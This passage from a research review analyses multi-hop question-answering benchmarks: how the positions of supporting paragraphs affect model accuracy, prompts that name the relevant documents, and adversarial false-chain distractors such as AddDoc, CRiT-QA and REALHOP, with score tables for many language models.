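This gives √(29.7 × 18.7) = 23.6 for Ministral, 31.7 for Qwen2.5-14B and 35.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The actual scores were lower by 2.0, 1.6 and 4.5 points, so independent noticing doesn't explain all of the loss. The strict weakest-link rule, which predicts a score equal to the weaker block's, gives 18.7, 28.2 and 32.0. These predictions are too low for the first two models and slightly too high for the third. The distance between the paragraphs could explain the remaining loss, because paragraphs in different blocks are at least six places apart.

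Results on longer questions are similar. With three gold paragraphs, Qwen3-8B scored 29.9 when all were at the beginning, 23.3 when all were in the middle, and 24.2 when only one was in the middle.

### The disagreement over distance

Zhang et al. present their results as a challenge to Baker et al. and Huang et al., who found that accuracy falls as gold paragraphs move apart. The data from Zhang et al. show that distance matters little on MuSiQue when gold paragraphs are one to five places apart within a block. The data give weaker support to the broader claim that a model's attention depends on the block and not on the exact place within it.

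Their own results on 2WikiMultiHopQA are the main counter-evidence. On its inference questions, with the gold paragraphs in the beginning block, increasing the distance between them from one place to five lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 36.6 to 25.0 and Ministral's from 31.7 to 20.7. In the middle and end blocks, the same change lowered scores by at most 3 points.

This pattern could come from either the distance between the gold paragraphs or their closeness to the start of the input. One gold paragraph was always first, so increasing the distance also moved the other further from the start. The split-block test can separate the two explanations because its gold paragraphs are always six places apart. When the pair moved from places 1 and 7 to places 6 and 12, Qwen2.5-14B's score on inference questions fell from 25.5 to 11.6. Four of the five models lost 10 to 14 points, and the fifth scored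 under 8 throughout. This drop must come from position, since the distance did not change.

The scores from Baker and colleagues agree with this. On MuSiQue, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.2 with the gold paragraphs at places 1 and 2, 53.8 at places 1 and 5, and 43.5 at places 5 and 6. All of these places would be in the beginning block, yet the score depends heavily on whether one gold paragraph comes first in the input. When one does, moving the other from place 2 to place 5 lowers the score by only 2.4 points, which is the opposite of a weakest-link effect, where the worse-placed paragraph would determine the score.

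The evidence suggests that the positions of the supporting paragraphs affect accuracy more than the distance between them, and many models seem to do best when those paragraphs are in the first few places. Distance probably lowers accuracy for some models, such as MPT-7B on HotpotQA. A full test would measure accuracy for all 190 pairs of places and check whether distance predicts anything that the two positions don't. No published study seems to have done this.

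The models in the block experiment showed little position bias on *NeoQA*, the multiple-choice benchmark about invented news events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because many of its questions need two separate facts, such as two dates, that a model can look up in either order. They also found that its distractors, which describe the same invented events, hide some of the bias. When they used distractors about other events, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.3 with the gold articles at the beginning and 58.5 with them at the end. They concede that the answer options may also help models.

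### Telling the model where to look

A model that answers wrongly when a gold paragraph is in the middle may have overlooked that paragraph, or it may have read both gold paragraphs and failed to connect them. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these failures apart by naming the gold documents in the prompt. The instruction began "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" and told the model to use those two as its main reference. The table gives the gain in exact match on MuSiQue when both gold paragraphs were in one block.

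| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 2.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The instruction helped every model in every block, and most where scores had been lowest. In the end block, the gains ranged from 4.83 to 11.49 points. The gains were smallest in thinking mode, as expected if models that reason at length find more of the evidence by themselves. Zhang and colleagues infer that scores drop in the middle and end blocks largely because models fail to find the facts, and much less because they fail to combine them.

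They also measured attention in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the named documents received a larger share of it, mostly in the later layers. But they chose the 100 examples from questions that the model answered correctly with the instruction, starting with those it had answered incorrectly without the instruction. The measurement therefore can't show how often more attention leads to a right answer.

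Wrong instructions also had a large effect. With one gold paragraph at the beginning and one in the middle, Qwen2.5-32B scored 30.5 without an instruction, 46.7 when the instruction named both gold paragraphs, 35.8 when it named one gold paragraph and one distractor, and 14.0 when it named two distractors. On *NeoQA*, wrong instructions did little harm, and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode kept its accuracy.

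### Finding the facts or combining them

Zhang and colleagues point out that the instruction directs the model's attention but also narrows the search from 18 documents to two, which may make the facts easier to combine as well. They therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on the points the model loses by failing to find the evidence.

The instruction may also make the model more likely to answer, because it tells the model that the answer is there, while the standard prompt allows "unanswerable" as a reply. Some of the gain could come from cases where the model had read the right paragraphs but declined to answer. An instruction stating only that the answer is somewhere in the documents would measure this, but the paper doesn't include one.

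Finding the relevant paragraphs and combining their information are not separate steps in a bridge question. If an instruction names the paragraph on Eldon, the model no longer has to link Lloyd Dane to Eldon, which is part of the reasoning. A model that appears to overlook the second paragraph may have failed to complete the first hop.

In the same paper, Qwen2.5-14B had an exact match of 41.6 when given only the two gold paragraphs. With both paragraphs in the middle of 18, it scored 28.2, and naming them raised this to 37.6, which recovers 71% of the loss. For Ministral, naming them recovered 42% of the loss in the middle block and 35% in the end block. Pointing to the right documents therefore doesn't fully cancel the effect of the distractors, even in a model whose attention it shifts.

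Most of the wrong answers have a cause other than trouble finding the gold paragraphs. Qwen2.5-14B failed 58% of the questions when given only those paragraphs. Exact match exaggerates this figure, but 43% would still be wrong even if a more lenient rule raised accuracy by 15 points. Some of these failures must come from wrong labels, needless refusals or careless reading rather than from failing to combine facts. The inference that finding is the bottleneck applies only to the points that models lose when the gold paragraphs move.

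Meng and colleagues measured more directly how well a model combines hops, by asking it each sub-question separately. The model saw only the two gold paragraphs, so it had no distractors to search through. It answered both sub-questions correctly for 14% of the English two-hop questions it got wrong. The rate was highest, at 18%, for Chinese questions with Chinese paragraphs. Most errors therefore involved at least one failed hop, and in a minority the model failed only to combine the two answers. When the team led the model through the sub-questions one at a time, its average F1 on this minority rose from about 7 to 40.

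A model can also answer correctly without using the whole chain. Huang and colleagues checked which first-hop facts Qwen2.5-7B already knew, then deleted the first-hop paragraph from MuSiQue inputs. On two-hop questions where the model didn't know the first fact, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 40.3% to 14.8%, so it had been relying on that paragraph. Its accuracy when answering directly fell only from 26.0% to 20.8%. The deletion didn't lower direct-answer accuracy on three-hop questions (28.6% before, 29.1% after), or the accuracy of the version trained on MuSiQue on four-hop questions (56.2% before, 57.2% after).

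This limits what the position experiments can show about longer questions. If a model gets the same score without a paragraph, moving that paragraph can't show whether the model has trouble finding it. A stronger design would first remove each gold paragraph in turn, keep the questions on which the model needs all of them, and then vary the positions of those paragraphs. Meng and colleagues filtered their questions in a similar way, which left 1,312.

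## Experiments with paragraphs written to mislead

Distractors found by search contain a tempting wrong answer only by chance. Some researchers instead write paragraphs that each support a particular wrong answer. A model then can't succeed by picking the only county or date in the input, and its wrong answers often show which paragraph misled it.

### False documents in 2019

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found 26 that a reader could answer by matching a few words of the question with one sentence. One question asks for the headquarters city of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier used to work. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without learning where Warrier worked.

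Their program, AddDoc, makes a false copy of the gold paragraph that contains the answer:

1. It replaces the answer with a word of related meaning, here "Delhi" for "Mumbai".
2. It replaces the company's name with a randomly chosen article title, here "Valencia Street Circuit". Otherwise the copy would place Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi, and the question would have two answers.
3. It puts the copy in the place of an ordinary distractor, so the number of paragraphs stays the same.

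The program also adds a real paragraph that contains the new title, because a model could otherwise learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else.

The table gives exact match scores on the original development questions and on the same questions with four false copies added. The two-hop model has an extra component that can focus on a different part of the question at each hop.

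| Model | Normal training, original | Normal training, false copies | Trained on false copies, original | Trained on false copies, false copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, also trained to mark evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop model | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop model, also trained to mark evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

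The baseline lost 37% of its score. For 96.3% of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer included text from a false copy. Training on false copies recovered most of the loss, and nearly all of it for models that also learned to mark evidence.

That recovery may reflect better reasoning, but a model trained on thousands of these copies could also learn to spot them. A paragraph that describes a racing circuit as an Indian IT company is odd in itself. Jiang and Bansal tested for one such cue, the unfamiliar titles, and found no sign that their models relied on it.

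Like the harder distractors that Min and colleagues tried, AddDoc can't make a question require multi-hop reasoning if a single paragraph answers it. For example, the paragraph on "The Babadook" is enough to tell who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut.

### A complete false chain

In the Warrier example, nothing else in the input leads to "Valencia Street Circuit", so a model that starts from Warrier and follows the first hop never reaches it. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) targeted the chain between the question and the answer, but added only one distracting sentence. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) wrote a paragraph for each hop, so that the false answer has a full chain of its own.

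One of their HotpotQA questions asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs hockey team played its home games. The false chain takes shape as follows:

1. The method starts from two sub-questions written by people. The first asks for the arena (the Androscoggin Bank Colisée) and the second for its number of seats (3,677).
2. Software analyses the grammar of the first sub-question and identifies "arena" as the thing it asks for. This word stays.
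3. The software then looks for a detail that describes something else in the sub-question, and finds "home".
4. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, proposes words to fill the gap. Filters discard those that are too close in meaning or too unlikely, and "home" becomes "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type.
5. GPT-4 receives the altered first sub-question, and the second with the arena's name blanked out. It invents a "Maple Leaf Arena" and writes one paragraph about the team's playoff games there and another that gives its capacity as 4,500.
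6. The two paragraphs replace two of the eight distractors.

The question is unchanged, so 3,677 is still the right answer. A model that overlooks the word "home" can follow a complete chain of reasoning to 4,500.

The table gives answer F1 before and after the change, with two or four false paragraphs. The two halves of the table use different questions, so their "before" scores differ. Longformer is the only model in the table trained on HotpotQA.

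| Model | Before | Two false paragraphs | Relative drop | Before | Four false paragraphs | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 | 36.5 | 23% | 40.9 | 26.1 | 36% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 | 53.9 | 18% | 72.7 | 51.3 | 29% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.9 | 50.1 | 26% | 68.7 | 43.4 | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 27% | 78.5 | 43.1 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 8% | 91.1 | 77.0 | 15% |
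| Longformer | 81.0 | 66.1 | 18% | 85.1 | 50.7 | 40% |

Every model's performance fell more with four false paragraphs than with two. GPT-4's fell the least, although its figures come from only 250 questions. Its performance fell even though it had written the false paragraphs itself.

Changes to the prompt helped little. When Llama-2-13B answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, its score on one set of questions fell by 16.2 points instead of 19.4.

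### Misleading words and misleading chains

Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 2,000 of the AddDoc questions from 2019 to three language models. F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral. They conclude that language models tend to ignore the misleading words that fooled older models but are still fooled by misleading chains of reasoning.

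The contrast is less sharp than that, because most of the loss in F1 doesn't require the false paragraphs to form a chain. Another test compared false paragraphs from the same false chain with false paragraphs from different chains, which did not connect. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost.

| Model | Connected false paragraphs | Unconnected false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15 | 7 |
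| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer | 18 | 23 |

The four prompted models lost 19 points on average when the paragraphs connected and about 15.5 when they didn't. Whether the paragraphs connected made a large difference only for the smallest model. In the condition closest to AddDoc, where every false paragraph answers a version of the second sub-question, the four models still lost 8 to 16 points.

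AddDoc therefore probably fails to mislead language models more because its text is poor than because the chain is missing. Its paragraphs contain obvious nonsense, while GPT-4's are fluent and answer almost the same question. The 50-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue also came from fluent text written to fit the question.

### Invented facts and false chains together

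Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, combined false chains with invented facts, so that a model can't recall the right answer either. They built their questions from MuSiQue, one of which asks for the county where Mark Dismore was born. The real answer is Hancock County, because he was born in Greenfield, Indiana. A language model alters such a question in five steps (the replacement names here are made up for illustration):

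1. It writes the intended reasoning as linked triples: Dismore was born in Greenfield, and Greenfield is in Hancock County.
2. It replaces each answer with a fictional one and keeps the question and the relations. Dismore is now born in Tolverick, in Orrin County.
3. It rewrites the gold paragraphs to fit.
4. It creates one false chain for each hop. The first departs from the true chain at the first hop, for example because Dismore went to school in Maskell, which is in Pryde County. The second departs at the second hop, for example because Tolverick buys its water from Corran County.
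5. It writes a short paragraph for every step that appears only in a false chain.

All the wrong answers are of the right type, so a model can't answer a question that asks for a county just by looking for one. A false chain that departs from the true one at the first hop needs a new paragraph for every hop, while one that departs at the last hop needs only one. If no steps repeat, a two-hop question has three false paragraphs, a three-hop question has six and a four-hop question has ten. The input contains these and the rewritten gold paragraphs, but none of MuSiQue's ordinary distractors.

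Yun and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives answer F1 for five of them.

| Model | Original MuSiQue | CRiT-QA | CRiT-QA, two hops | CRiT-QA, four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.5 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.7 | 49.0 | 52.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 46.5 |

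All ten models scored lower on CRiT-QA than on MuSiQue, and lowest on CRiT-QA's four-hop questions. Those questions also come with the most false paragraphs, so the results don't show how much of the decline is due to the longer chain.

The MuSiQue column appears to hold gold-only scores, because the figures for Qwen and Gemini are identical to those that Yun and colleagues report for the gold paragraphs alone. They also scored these two models with the invented facts but no false chains, which separates the two changes:

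| Input | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 47.4 | 74.0 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 31.2 | 62.0 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 25.2 | 57.3 |
| Question only | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The invented facts lowered the two models' scores by 16 and 12 points, while the false chains lowered them by only 6 and 5. Gemini's score on the full test is 57.3 in this experiment but 53.9 in the main results. With the lower score, the false chains' effect on Gemini is 8 points. The false chains therefore account for less than half of the drop on CRiT-QA.

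Yun and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the difficulty of setting aside memorised facts. Results from *CofCA* (2024), an earlier test with invented facts, are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4 had an F1 of 82.3 on its questions based on Wikipedia and 62.8 on those based on altered facts, and many of the right answers came with a wrong chain of reasoning. But Yun and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their paragraphs, and this may also have damaged some of them. They don't report a check by people.

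### Newer models

*REALHOP*, published in September 2026, reused 300 questions from Bhuiya and colleagues, each with two connected false paragraphs, to test three newer models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The models answered 87.8% of these questions correctly on average, compared with 81.2% of 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions. The two samples contain different questions, so the false paragraphs didn't necessarily help, but they no longer seem to do much harm.

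The same models scored 63.8% on FalseCoTQA, a 2025 set that adds false chains to MuSiQue questions, and 87.4% on ordinary MuSiQue questions. The two sets also use different samples, so false chains may not explain the whole difference.

*REALHOP* compares results on the same questions with and without its own false chains. In its main example, the question is about a manuscript by the son of a fictional Evan Hale. The son wrote "Winter Letters", displayed at Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote "Cedar Pages", displayed at West Museum. The family relation is the only clue to which museum is correct. The researchers add such sentences to the existing MuSiQue paragraphs and keep the original text. The table gives accuracy on 73 questions.

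| Model | Original questions | Invented names | Invented names and false chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 68.5 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.9 | 72.6 | 37.0 |
| Average of six earlier models | 65.5 | 58.8 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.2 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 94.3 | 90.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of these three newer models | 94.9 | 93.0 | 82.8 |

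The false chains lowered the earlier models' scores by 39 points and the newer models' by 10. The invented names alone lowered them by 7 and 2 points respectively, much less than the invented facts did in CRiT-QA. Each of the 73 questions is worth 1.4 points, far less than the difference between the generations.

On the full set of 790 questions, the newer models scored between 68.5% and 83.5% with false chains, and between 86% and 89% on the originals. Of their wrong answers with false chains, 64 to 70% exactly matched the answer at the end of a false chain. This pattern does not appear when a model misses a gold paragraph among ordinary distractors.

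False chains in long inputs remain hard for most models. *REALHOP* includes 216 questions with inputs of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, each with a true chain and false chains scattered through the documents. Among 16 models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, 82.6%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 64.5%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 41.2%, and Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, with 26.1%. When the questions were multiple choice, with the ends of false chains as the three wrong options, Claude Opus 5 reached 94.4%. *REALHOP* has no version of these questions without false chains, so their effect can't be separated from that of length.

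### Whether the altered questions still have one answer

A false chain is a fair test only if it doesn't create a second correct answer. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions by hand and found no contradiction with the original answer. Bhuiya and colleagues found none in 100 examples made by changing a name. They also checked all 132 examples made by changing another kind of word and discarded the 13 that contained contradictions. With none found in 100 examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far too low to explain losses of 20 points.

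A false paragraph can make a question ambiguous if it is too similar to the gold paragraph. The Maple Leaf Arena paragraph is about the team's playoff games, but hockey teams normally play some of their playoff games at home, so a careful reader could conclude that the team had two home arenas. The gold paragraph still favours the Colisée because it explicitly mentions home games, but the question is less clear than it was without the false paragraph. A false chain that starts from a different name avoids this problem. For example, another question asks about a game developed by Bally Midway, and its false paragraph is about a game by Atari.

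Few human scores exist for the altered questions. Bhuiya and colleagues gave 49 of the questions to five people, who answered 70.6% correctly on average. At least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions. They saw only the relevant sentences, true and false, and chose from four or five options, so their task was much easier than the models'. Two of the five said the sources contradicted each other on five questions, and the researchers agreed in one case.

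Bhuiya and colleagues are wrong to take this as strong evidence that the false paragraphs don't affect people, because nobody answered the same questions without them. A score of 70.6% on such an easy version could mean that the false chains mislead people too, or only that some participants read carelessly. CRiT-QA has no human score. The annotators for *REALHOP* saw the intended answer and judged whether the evidence supported it, which checks the questions but doesn't measure how well people answer them.

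Automatic editing can also introduce errors that are easy to miss. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to replace bridge entities in MuSiQue questions, and its checks rejected 748 of 6,944 candidates (11%). In 487 cases, the name to be replaced was part of the answer, so replacing it also changed the answer.

Altering text can make a test too easy as well as unfair. Han and colleagues studied models that judge whether a set of paragraphs contains a complete chain. They broke chains in HotpotQA by changing the bridge entity in the second gold paragraph, then scored each paragraph separately by how probable its text was to a language model. This score doesn't depend on the chain, yet it ranked the original above the broken version in 99.7% of 2,214 pairs.

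A question-answering model might use the same kind of trace to dismiss false paragraphs, though Han and colleagues didn't test this. The risk is greatest when only the false text is artificial. In the questions by Bhuiya and colleagues, the gold paragraphs come from Wikipedia, while the false ones describe things that don't exist. A model that learned much of Wikipedia in training could favour the paragraphs that match it, which may be one reason newer models do so well on these questions. CRiT-QA is less open to this shortcut because a language model wrote or rewrote all of its paragraphs.

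### Removing a hop when a false chain is present

False chains are most informative in combination with the removal of evidence. *REALHOP* takes the questions that a model answers correctly, deletes one gold paragraph (or its supporting sentences) at a time, and counts how often the right answer is lost. A high rate means that the answers depend on the evidence for each hop. These are averages for the three newer models:

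| Questions | Right answers lost after a deletion |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% |
| MuSiQue with the false chains of FalseCoTQA | 43.5% |
| HotpotQA with the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues | 48.9% |
| MuSiQue with invented names and the false chains of *REALHOP* | 94.4% |

With ordinary distractors, the models usually recovered the answer from memory or from the remaining paragraphs. But when there is a false chain, the remaining paragraphs often support two answers, and the model needs the missing hop to choose between them. The models kept 90 to 93% of their right answers when a similar amount of background text was deleted from the *REALHOP* questions, so deleting a hop didn't do harm merely by disturbing the text.

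Part of the 94.4% is automatic. An invented name can't come from memory, so deleting the paragraph that contains it always loses the answer. In the 73-question comparison, which has 39 two-hop, 23 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, this alone would account for about 41% of deletions. The total rate there was 57.9% with invented names and 91.3% once the false chains were added. The rate for the earlier hops follows:

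invented names only: (57.9 − 41) ÷ (100 − 41) ≈ 29%

with false chains: (91.3 − 41) ÷ (100 − 41) ≈ 85%

Without false chains, the models could therefore usually answer without an earlier hop, even though they had never seen the names before, but with false chains they rarely could.

A model that guessed among the candidate answers would also lose most of its right answers after a deletion, because it had got them by luck. With five candidates, it would be right only about 20% of the time even with all the evidence. The three newer models were right 83% of the time, which guessing can't explain. The six earlier models averaged 19.5%, so guessing could have explained a high rate of lost answers for them.
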